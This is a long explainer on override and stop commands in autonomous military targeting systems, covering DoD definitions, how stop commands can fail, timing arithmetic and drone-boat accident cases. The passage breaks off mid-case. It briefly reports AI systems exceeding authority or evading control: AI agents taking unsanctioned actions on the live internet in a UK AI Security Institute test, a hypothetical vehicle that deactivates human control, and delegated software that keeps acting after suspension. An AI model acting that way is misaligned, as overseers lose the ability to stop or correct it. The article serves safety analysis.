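# Human override of autonomous military targeting systems: why a failed stop command is treated as the most serious safety defect

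## What is a human override in an autonomous targeting system?

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. A human override is any action by which a person cancels or replaces what the weapon is doing or about to do. Some overrides change the target or hand control back to the operator. A stop command is an override that tells the weapon to end an attack, cease fire or shut down.

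According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, the prevailing definition of autonomous weapons covers ordinary equipment that has existed for decades as well as futuristic machines, and the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of it. A familiar example is the automatic gun that a warship carries as its last defence against missiles. Radar finds the missile, a computer aims the gun, and in automatic mode the gun fires without anyone approving the burst, though a sailor at a console can stop it. A loitering munition, by contrast, is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving into a target.

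The US rules for these weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its vocabulary is still in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described a lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A month before that article, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so later editions may word the definitions differently.

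### The steps of an attack

Armed forces describe an attack as a sequence, sometimes called a "kill chain". They divide it in different ways, but eight steps cover most of it: detect, track, identify, select, authorise, fire, guide and assess.

On the ship, the captain decides when to switch the gun on and in which directions it may fire. The gun's radar then detects an object low over the water, and the computer tracks it by following the echo and working out its speed and course. An operator who knows the echo is a flock of birds can delete the track. To identify the object, the computer compares it with a profile of an attacking missile (fast, low, closing on the ship). An operator can correct the label, for instance by marking a returning helicopter as friendly.

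The next step is target selection, which the US Department of Defense defines as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. This wording makes it easy to confuse selecting an object with identifying it, which only means determining what it is. Selecting it means deciding that the weapon will attack it, so a radar system may label thirty aircraft without selecting any of them.

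Authorisation is the permission to fire. In a manual mode, an operator gives it for this one missile by pressing a button. In automatic mode, the captain has already given it by switching the mode on, and it covers any target that fits the profile until someone withdraws it. Once the gun fires, an operator can cut the burst short but cannot recall the shells. Ordinary shells have almost no guidance, so the computer can correct only the aim of later rounds. Finally, the radar assesses the result, and the operator can intervene again by stopping the gun from firing at falling debris or swinging to a new target.

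An entire engagement can take less than a minute. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that radar first detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If the gun can hit it only within the last 2 kilometres, all the firing must happen in less than seven seconds. An operator could perhaps approve one such engagement in time, but hardly six at once, which is why there is an automatic mode. The time to override an attack, from the first sign that it is wrong to the last moment a person can stop it, is limited in the same way and may be a few seconds or none.

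A loitering munition goes through the same steps at a different pace. Its search may be long, which can give an operator plenty of time to examine and reject a possible target. Once the dive begins, little time remains. Guidance matters far more than it does for the gun, because the munition steers all the way down and an operator with a working radio link may still be able to divert it.

People and software can also split the steps in ways that are hard to see from outside. Outlook India (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to the investigation, operators directed the drone towards the gas station, and onboard software then selected the specific object to hit, probably a set of propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, along with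 software that appeared to use visual recognition. The account is based on information from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic examiners, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapon systems almost entirely by who or what performs the selection step. In the US Department of Defense's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Every other step can be automatic, because the glossary entry allows the machine to acquire, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end. A ship's gun could therefore carry out seven of the eight steps by itself and remain semi-autonomous, as long as a sailor selects the missile as its target.

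Since 2023 the directive's glossary has defined a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, and has excluded general classes or types of target. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new edition. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he explains that the term had caused considerable confusion and bears directly on how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon may have. On the ship, an operator who marks four missiles on the screen and tells the gun to attack them has selected a specific target group. If the operator instead tells the gun to attack anything that flies like an anti-ship missile, that is a type of target, and the gun is working as an autonomous weapon.

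The same test applies to loitering munitions. *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that predates the 2023 edition, classes a loitering munition as non-autonomous if it waits for the right moment to strike a target that a person has already designated. The same drone would count as autonomous if it were sent to look for any air-defence radar of a certain model.

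Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further operator input. The US Department of Defense glossary defines an operator-supervised system as an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon system fails. A stop button does not meet this definition if it works only after the damage is done or only while the rest of the weapon is working properly. The glossary does not specify a time limit or a measure of unacceptable damage.

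The ship's gun in automatic mode is a standard example of an operator-supervised weapon. The directive requires senior review for most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks (so many missiles at once that they threaten to overwhelm the defence). The exemption covers only materiel targets (equipment, not people).

One weapon can belong to more than one class. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from a law-of-war centre at West Point, criticises the American definitions as too imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on their operating mode. Its example is the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system, which protects bases on land much as the gun protects a ship. Scharre likewise names the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's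 Patriot air defence system as weapons with modes of varying autonomy. The criticism is fair, but classifying the mode instead of the machine reduces the problem. The mode is also the more useful unit for studying overrides, because operators can command a change of mode.

### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected, "on the loop" when the weapon can attack on its own but a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody can do either. These terms correspond roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without supervision.

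Choosing a target and being able to interrupt an attack are separate forms of control, and a weapon can have either one without the other. A fire-and-forget missile homes on its target after launch without help from the crew. The US Department of Defense's glossary counts it as semi-autonomous so long as procedures maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the area its seeker covers when the seeker switches on. A person is therefore in the loop when the target is selected, but may have no way to call the missile off after launch. When a ship's gun in automatic mode fires at a missile, nobody has selected that target, but somebody can stop the firing.

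The word "loop" appears nowhere in the directive's policy sections or glossary. No treaty yet defines phrases such as "on the loop", and Outlook India notes that they are not universally agreed legal classifications. It adds that the real degree of control depends on a system's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before the weapon strikes. In September 2026, states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that two months later, at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

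### Five things that "override" can mean

The US Department of Defense uses several verbs for human intervention. Operators can "override operation" of a supervised weapon and "terminate engagements", and they must have clear procedures to "deactivate system functions". The department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. The glossary defines none of these verbs, which cover at least five different actions with different results for the two example weapons.

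| Action | Ship's automatic gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse approval | The gun holds fire. Available only in a mode that requires approval. | The drone goes on circling. |
| Divert the weapon in flight | Impossible with ordinary shells. | The drone breaks off its dive and climbs away, or steers for empty ground. |
| Cease fire | The burst ends. Shells already in the air fly on. | Means little for a single drone, which attacks once. In a group, it holds back those that have not yet dived. |
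| Switch off the autonomous mode | The gun still tracks, but fires only at what an operator selects. | The operator takes over the choice of target, and perhaps the flying. |
| Shut the whole system down | The ship loses its last defence against missiles. | The drone lands or falls, with a live warhead unless its design disarms it. |

Refusing approval is the only action in the table that has the same effect as doing nothing. If a sailor who must approve each engagement is distracted, or the console goes dead, the gun does not fire. With every other action, the attack goes ahead unless the operator notices the error and gives the command, the command reaches the weapon, and the weapon carries it out, all within the time available to intervene. Moving a gun from manual to automatic therefore changes more than its speed, because an absent or confused operator no longer prevents it from firing.

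Depending on the design, a cease-fire command may end only the current burst and leave the automatic mode running, so that the gun opens fire again on the next object that fits the profile. To protect a friendly helicopter, an officer would need to switch off the autonomous mode, or shut down the gun and leave the ship exposed. For a drone in the air, shutdown may be the worst available command, because the drone would come down wherever it lost power.

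Shutting down a weapon by hand requires somebody close to it. Scharre points out that the 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from special approval only if people were near them and could, for example, turn them off manually after a malfunction. The 2023 edition drops that condition for networked defence of installations and for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If the ship's gun were on a vessel with no crew, an operator would have to shut it down over a communications link.

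Some stops involve no person. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Automatic termination is a built-in limit, not an override, though both may use the same machinery to stop the attack.

### "Failure" and "unintended engagement"

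An operator uses an override when something has gone wrong or looks about to. The US Department of Defense directive has two terms for this. One is failure, which it defines as an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It also lists human error and faulty interaction between person and machine, so a working gun can be part of a failure if its display misleads its operator. The directive does not rank these causes or list the loss of the stop function separately.

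The US Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force that hits people or objects its commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the ship's gun shoots at the friendly helicopter, that is an unintended engagement. It may also be one if the gun hits the right missile but stray shells hit a fishing boat. Because the definition depends on what the people in charge intended, a commander who deliberately attacks a building on bad intelligence has arguably not caused an unintended engagement, however terrible the result.

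Failures and unintended engagements overlap only in part. A gun that jams as a missile approaches has failed without engaging anything. Yet in its glossary, the department defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Scharre notes that this explanation is new in the 2023 edition, and reads it to mean that the department does not expect zero failures.

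A ship's gun that never fires will never hit a helicopter, but it will also let every missile through. A sailor who mistakenly stops the gun over a false alarm while a real missile is approaching also puts the whole crew at risk. The glossary gives no figure for "acceptable."

The stop function matters more when a weapon uses AI to recognize targets. Deep neural networks are often hard to explain, as Scharre observes, so operators cannot list in advance the objects the software will mislabel as targets. Errors that testing misses will appear during an attack, when the remaining protection against them is a command that stops the weapon in time.

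## What does it mean for a weapon to reject or ignore a stop command?

An override failure occurs when a weapon does not reach the commanded safe state in time, whatever the cause. The radio message may never arrive, the software may discard it, a fin may jam, or the weapon may break off its attack a second too late. People who say that a weapon "ignored" an order usually know only that the attack continued. To find out why, an investigator has to trace the command along its whole route.

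### The route of a stop command

Suppose a loitering munition is diving at a vehicle that its software has labelled an air-defence radar. The operator sees on the video that the vehicle is a fire engine. Eight things must happen before the operator can be sure the munition has turned away.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The video lags or freezes. | An attack that looks normal. |
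| Decide to stop | The operator waits for a clearer picture or for a superior's permission. | A doubtful target getting closer. |
| Press the control | The operator picks the wrong munition on the screen, or completes half of a two-part action. | Nothing, or a stop confirmed for the wrong munition. |
| Transmit | Terrain, distance or jamming blocks the signal. | No reply, perhaps a link warning. |
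| Authenticate | The munition's software cannot verify the sender. | A rejection notice if the designers provided one, otherwise no reply. |
| Choose between competing commands | Another command ranks higher than the stop. | "Received", and no change. |
| Act | A processor freezes or a fin jams. | "Accepted", while the dive continues. |
| Confirm | The reply gets lost, or the screen shows the order instead of the result. | An alarm about a munition that has turned away, or reassurance about one that has not. |

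The faults in the first two rows are largely human, since people can be slow or inattentive even when every part of the control works. From the third row on, design matters more. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of recommendations for people who build and manage uncrewed vehicles, covers most of these steps. One of its examples is a kill switch that requires two separate actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental use. Two actions take longer than one, so the department recommends an interface efficient enough for the operator to finish both before the mishap occurs.

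### A command that never arrives

Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the channel between operator and weapon, a condition known as lost link. A stop command that doesn't reach the weapon has no effect, and the operator receives no reply. The console looks the same if the munition receives the command and turns away but its reply is lost. Both cases would count as failures under the US Department of Defense directive, because a perceived loss of function is enough, although only the munition that never received the command would go on to hit its target.

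Precautions that make firing safer can make stopping less reliable. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends that safety-significant commands require at least two independent messages in the right order. If one message is lost, a weapon told to fire does not fire, but a weapon told to stop keeps attacking. The guide also suggests that designers consider an expiry time for such commands. This makes sense for an order to fire, which should not take effect when a broken link comes back a minute later, but a stop command that arrives late may still be worth carrying out. Neither recommendation makes an exception for stop commands, so the designers of each weapon have to recognize the difference themselves.

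### A command that the software refuses

Sometimes a stop command arrives intact but the weapon's software discards it. The Department of Defense advises that an uncrewed vehicle accept commands only from its authorised controller and perform only valid ones, meaning those it is allowed or able to perform in its current mode. If a command fails this check, the vehicle should not perform it, but should report it and fall back on a preset action. The department's two examples of a preset action are doing nothing and going to a fail-safe state, which is a condition designers choose in case something goes wrong, such as idling or disarming. Doing nothing is harmless for a parked robot, but a munition already in a dive would complete its attack.

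A weapon may reject a stop command because it is in a mode that does not allow one. A munition's software might accept "break off" during the search and the approach, but not during the last part of the dive. The designers may have had a good reason, since a late swerve could carry a live warhead into a crowded street. But an operator who has not memorised which commands work in each phase sees only that a command that worked a minute ago no longer does.

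A weapon can also reject a stop command because the sender fails authentication. The weapon has to check who is sending, because an enemy who could forge stop commands could disable every munition in the air. The same check can block a friendly operator whose code has expired or whose shift has just ended. The department recommends that a vehicle take commands from a single authorised controller at a time, and that during a handover the first operator keep control until the second has confirmed receiving the necessary data. If the first operator spots the fire engine just after handing over, the software no longer recognises the console sending the stop command. For test ranges and training, the department suggests that designers consider letting several operators order a ceasefire, which makes a stop easier to send but also makes accidental stops more likely.

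A weapon may also ignore a stop because another command has higher priority. Suppose the munition's collision-avoidance routine issues a steering command just as the operator's stop arrives, and the designers ranked collision avoidance first. The munition swerves around a power line and then, if the software has dropped the stop, resumes its dive. The department's guide recommends that no priority rule keep a vehicle in an unsafe mode. It also says that a vehicle should never override human control or a human request to regain it. Taken literally, this means that an authenticated stop must be valid in every mode in which the weapon can do harm. The designers who disabled "break off" for the end of the dive would then have departed from the guide, even if they had a good reason.

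A weapon needs no will to reject or ignore a stop command, even if it can learn. When software refuses a command, it has compared a message with a list or a code and found no match, much as a cash machine declines a mistyped PIN. A programmer wrote the rule long before the attack, and it gives the same result whatever the weapon is aimed at. Investigators can look for that rule and try to find out who approved it and what the operators knew about it. The word "refused" fits less well when a system has learned part of its behaviour, because a rule that no programmer wrote may be blocking the command. The guide includes a hypothetical vehicle of this kind, which deactivates human control while learning to get round obstructions and then has a collision that its operator could have prevented.

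The department recommends that the console report a rejected command immediately. An operator who knows that the mode is wrong can change it and try again. Without the notice, a rejected command looks like a lost link, and the operator may spend the remaining seconds trying to fix the radio.

### A command that the weapon accepts but does not carry out

A munition may accept the command and keep diving because something has broken, or because the command covers less than the operator thinks. The Department of Defense lists movement, machine learning, autonomous behaviour and firing sequences as separate examples of operations an operator might abort. It recommends that designers identify which functions can be aborted and include them in the abort command. If they leave out the firing sequence, a vehicle may stop moving on command but still fire.

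If the computer that mislabelled the fire engine also handles stop commands, a single fault can both produce the wrong target and disable the stop command, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The department therefore recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, as a back door that works even when the AI functions would otherwise prevent the abort. It notes that this may require a separate command pathway, and it qualifies the operator's ability to abort with the words "if appropriate and feasible".

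What counts as having stopped is also unclear. An abort is supposed to bring the vehicle to a safe state, but the guide defines that term in two different ways. In the main text, a safe state is one whose risk is acceptable for the operating mode and environment, so an armed weapon is in a safe state while it is attacking a target. In the glossary, it is a state in which the system can do no harm to people or anything else. Anyone who specifies a stop command has to choose between these definitions, because a munition that breaks off its dive and circles with an armed warhead might meet the first but not the second.

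### A confirmation that is wrong

A false confirmation can do more harm than no reply, because an operator who sees the word "stopped" will turn to the next problem, while one who gets no reply will probably try again.

The Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* already called for a vehicle's response to show the operator whether the vehicle received the input and whether the input changed its condition as intended. A badly designed console shows "stopped" as soon as somebody presses the button, even though neither has been confirmed. The 2021 edition recommends that vehicles report their real-time status as well as the status the operator commanded. Its general rule is to consider a vehicle unsafe until someone can verify a safe state.

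Verification gets harder when one command goes to several machines. The 2021 guide considers a vehicle that fails to act on a safe-state command sent to its whole group, and the department recommends that such a vehicle be capable of an individual abort. This helps only if the operator knows which vehicle has kept going. If five munitions receive a stop command and only four turn away, a single green light for the group doesn't show that the fifth is still going. The department therefore recommends that, in a mission with five drones, the required information on all five stay on display until the mission ends.

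A stop command can also fail when software has delegated work to other software. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The operator's screen confirms the suspension, yet a second program, to which the system had handed part of the work, goes on rerouting shipments by another path even after it is too late to cancel them safely. The equivalent among weapons would be a drone that has already passed its target's position to a second drone. Stopping the first would not stop the second unless the command reached both. The article argues that an AI model's own account cannot establish that an intervention worked, and that operators need records the AI cannot alter from the systems that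 grant permissions and execute actions.

A stop can also take effect and then lapse. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may execute without fresh human input. In his example, a loitering munition loses its datalink and its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, so the software correctly narrows what the munition may do. Then the link briefly returns, or one clean position update arrives, and the software restores full permission at once. If the readings hover around a threshold, permission may switch on and off repeatedly.

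Oktenli writes about permissions that software withdraws by itself, but a stop command could also be cancelled this way if the software stored it as another condition that a good sensor reading can clear. He proposes that permissions shrink immediately and return only after persistent valid evidence, independent corroboration, new operator input or some combination of these. After an operator's stop, only new operator input seems sufficient, because a clean sensor reading has no bearing on why the operator pressed the button.

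### A stop that comes too late

Every part of the route can work and the attack can still go ahead, because each step takes time. A stop works only if

noticing + deciding + sending + the weapon's own reaction < time to intervene

The time to intervene starts at the first sign that the attack is wrong, whether or not the operator has seen it.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. When the first sign of the error appears on the video, the munition is 1,500 metres from the fire engine and flying at 60 metres a second, so it will arrive in 25 seconds. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice the error and 6 to decide. Sending the command takes 2 seconds, and the munition needs another 5 to process it and steer clear. The total is 21 seconds, which leaves 4 to spare.

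At 100 metres a second, the munition arrives in 15 seconds. The steps still take 21 seconds, so the stop comes 6 seconds late and the munition hits the fire engine even though every part worked.

Faster electronics would barely help at that speed. The operator alone uses 14 of the 15 seconds, so sending the command and reacting to it, which now take 7 seconds together, would have to take one. Showing the error earlier would help more. If the first sign appeared at a little over 2,100 metres instead of 1,500, the stop would succeed with no other change.

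Even at 60 metres a second, the operator has no real chance to try again. The operator first sends the command at the 14-second mark, and a repeat would have to go out by the 18-second mark because sending and reaction take the last 7 of the 25 seconds. If the command takes 2 seconds to arrive and the acknowledgement takes 2 more to come back, the operator cannot know that a reply is missing until the 18-second mark.

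In practice, the time each step takes also varies. An operator who usually notices an error in 8 seconds may need 13 on a bad day, which brings the total to 26 seconds and makes the stop late, even if the average time meets the deadline. An average response time can hide occasional delays that exceed a critical deadline, according to an article in Eurasia Review.

Rocket safety rules deal with the same problem, because someone must be able to end the flight of a straying rocket before it endangers the public. An older US launch rule, *Time delay analysis*, required the mean time between the violation of a flight rule and the moment the safety system could end the flight, along with a distribution of the delays that included variation in human response time. The delay was measured from the violation itself, so it included the time someone took to notice it. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development*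 (2021), guidance from the US aviation regulator, divides the delay into hardware, software, communication, the safety officer's decision and the pilot's action. Apart from the pilot's action, this list is close to the one for the munition.

### Defining loss of control by a deadline

A proposal in Eurasia Review makes the timing condition part of its definition of control. The people responsible for an AI system must be able to prevent, stop or contain any serious action it takes beyond its authority within "the time the mission requires". If evidence shows that they cannot, control has failed for that operation, and nobody has to prove that the machine intended to defy anyone. Under the proposal, the response includes confirming the effect, although a munition can turn away before anyone has confirmed it.

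The proposal reserves the term "failure of operational control" for systems that people cannot contain in time, as distinct from systems that only exceed their authority. Its example of a contained violation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a cyber evaluation there, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That would be too slow to stop a diving munition, and the proposal sets no single time limit for all systems. If evidence of control is missing or unreliable, the proposal classes control as "unverified" and would reduce the system's permissions until the organisation can justify them.

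Official documents come close to this definition but do not quite state it. The US Department of Defense directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes a deadline, the onset of unacceptable damage. The department's 2021 guide calls for an abort that finishes "in the required timeframe", but leaves each programme to determine that timeframe. The guide lists loss of command and control and loss of communications as separate safety concerns, but its glossary has no entry for the first.

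The nearest civilian document is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies. It describes an ideal transfer of control as happening within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, but "reasonable" by itself gives a test engineer nothing to measure. The specification is stricter about missing evidence, classing every uncertain state as unsafe.

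The weak point in the October proposal is the phrase "the time the mission requires". A commander could read it as whatever time suits the mission, but what matters to the crew of the fire engine is how soon the munition arrives. Elsewhere the author uses a better measure, the time available before unacceptable harm. Even that is awkward for weapons that are too fast for anyone to stop, such as a ship's gun in automatic mode. For these, the author wants people to set limits in advance and enforce them with mechanisms that the AI cannot rewrite or bypass. By that standard, the gun is under control as long as it fires only within its limits, even if nobody has time to stop a particular burst.

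## How have stop functions failed in tests and in service?

Public records describe four accidents in enough detail to reconstruct them. Three happened during US Navy tests of uncrewed boats in 2025, and the fourth in 2007 at a South African army training ground, where an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers.

None of these cases involved an autonomous weapon attacking a target. The boats were being tested, and the gun was in a manual mode with its crew beside it. The cases are still informative, because a drone boat has to receive commands, check them and change modes much as a loitering munition does. The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, aircraft lost after a link failure and the 2023 "rogue drone" story, which described no real event, raise other questions.

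Strictly speaking, an accident is an override failure only if someone commanded the system to enter a safe state. If nobody could send a stop command, the accident may be just as bad, but it needs a different remedy because there was no stop function to repair.

### A drone boat under tow, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor Marina in California. The uncrewed boats were 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), made by BlackSea Technologies. They were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly, which was less than two months from its deadline. The test was mainly meant to try out two competing autonomous operating systems, one from L3Harris and one from Anduril, both defence contractors. Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, gives the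 fullest account, and Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the passage.

As a precaution, the drones left the dock with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. One that ran the L3Harris software lurched forward after its autonomy mode came on. In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object. A boat on a shorter tow line cannot do that, which may be why it sped up, slowed down and swung from one side of the towboat to the other while still attached. The towboat capsized and its captain went into the water. The drone then turned back and advanced towards the towboat at speed, although the 80-metre rule required it to stay away. Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear.

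The captain had no way to take control of the drone. The captain of another towboat steered his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and the crew of a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted three minutes, and the man was not seriously injured.

The following week, a spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. Manson reports that a safety investigation later traced it to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock meant to keep the boat from switching into autonomy mode. L3Harris told her that the operator was not its employee.

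This explanation is incomplete, because releasing a lock allows a mode change but does not cause one. The same message may have released the lock and changed the mode, the software may have switched modes as soon as the lock opened, or there may have been a second command that nobody has described. There is some support for a software fault. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters reporter David Jeans that the accident combined human error with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

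The Navy ordered a safety stand-down and added procedures. The boats also received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The button is the more important change, because a wrong message from a dock operator should no longer be enough on its own to start the boat. The button is less certain to help a captain already in trouble. He would have to reach the drone to press it, and it is unclear from Manson's description whether pressing it would stop a boat already in autonomy mode.

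On the published evidence, this was not an override failure in the strict sense. The captain could not send a stop command, and neither Manson nor the Navy mentions anyone else sending one or explains how the drone eventually stopped. It would count as an override failure if the test logs showed that someone on the dock had ordered the drone to stop and it kept going.

### Boats that rejected commands, May 2025

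The month before, the Navy had tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for directing many uncrewed vehicles at once, but boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them adrift among the other vessels in the exercise. Navy personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore and finished at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the failure, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the key passage. It is unclear how many boats idled; The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says over a dozen, while Anduril says several.

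Here the software did reject commands, but this was not an override failure either, because the Journal does not describe the rejected inputs as stop commands, and an idling boat is already doing roughly what a stop command would make it do. Idling is a typical fail-safe state. If the preset action had been different, such as holding the last course and speed, the Navy might have had a fleet of moving boats that nobody could direct.

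Even so, idling was not harmless. The Department of Defense defines a safe state in two ways, as one where the risk is acceptable in the current environment and as one where the system cannot do any harm, and these definitions lead to different conclusions here. A motionless boat on an empty sea arguably meets both. During an exercise at night, another vessel may hit it, and somebody has to go out and remove it.

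In a routine follow-up report on the episode, four sailors accused Anduril of continuous security and safety violations and of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Journal called such comments unusual for a report of this type. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. That doesn't contradict the sailors' warning, which was about what the software might do after that night.

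Anduril replied to this and other critical coverage in a blog post. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company acknowledged that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large integration events, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place to find such problems. It also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside, and suggested that its competitors were behind the stories. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, told Semafor's *Anduril CEO* that this is what happens when a company disrupts an industry.

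Integration events are useful because it is much better to discover at a test than in a war that boats reject their commands. But Chomsky's summary does not describe the fault, so outsiders cannot judge whether the correction would have satisfied the four sailors. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that Anduril and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai have since used Lattice on a 368-ton support vessel, in a demonstration of about three and a half hours near Long Beach. The companies say that the trial included responses to system failures, with shore stations monitoring in real time. This is the sellers' own account, and it does not show that the boats from May 2025 would now accept their commands.

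### A collision between two drone boats, July 2025

Weeks after the towboat accident, the Navy held another test off California to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix what Jeans calls a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over the deck and crashed back into the water.

The videos are good evidence that the collision happened and of which boats were in it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* identified the drifting boat by its appearance as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a BlackSea GARC. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a version of the Reuters story, adds that two sources verified the footage and that one hull was marked GARC-096.

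The cause is much less certain. Jeans's anonymous source attributed this accident, like the one in June, to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Two other people told Jeans that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Jeans does not report that L3Harris software was steering either boat, and none of the organisations involved has publicly described a technical fix.

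It is impossible to say whether this was an override failure, because Jeans does not mention anyone ordering the moving GARC to stop. The officials were busy with the stalled boat and would have had little time to switch their attention, because a GARC can exceed 40 knots, according to SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms*. At 40 knots it covers 80 metres, the separation that the L3Harris software required in June, in under four seconds. The speed of the boat in the video is not public.

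When several vehicles operate together, stopping one creates a hazard for the others unless they are notified and can steer around it. An operator who puts one boat into its fail-safe state may therefore also need to stop or redirect the boats near it. The same is true when a boat stalls on its own, as the Corsair did, except that the operator then has no warning.

These boats have moved from testing into service. The Pentagon confirmed in 2026 that it was using GARCs for patrols in the conflict with Iran, and SOFX lists surveillance, mine countermeasures and communications relay among their missions. In June 2026, a drone boat rescued the crew of an American helicopter that Iran had shot down, according to Axios' *Drone boat rescues U.S. helicopter crew shot down by Iran* (2026). The GARC can also serve as a self-guided munition with up to 1,000 pounds of payload, though the Pentagon did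 not address that use. In that role, an unintended switch to autonomy mode could cause far more harm than the capsizing of a towboat.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, October 2007

On the morning of 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon guns stood in a line at the Combat Training Centre in Lohatla, 20 metres apart and all facing the same way. Their crews were firing live ammunition for the first time in the exercise, at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, described two firing modes. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within boundaries that a computer enforces. In manual mode, which was in use that morning, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position.

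The gun at the far right had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second along the line of neighbouring guns. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

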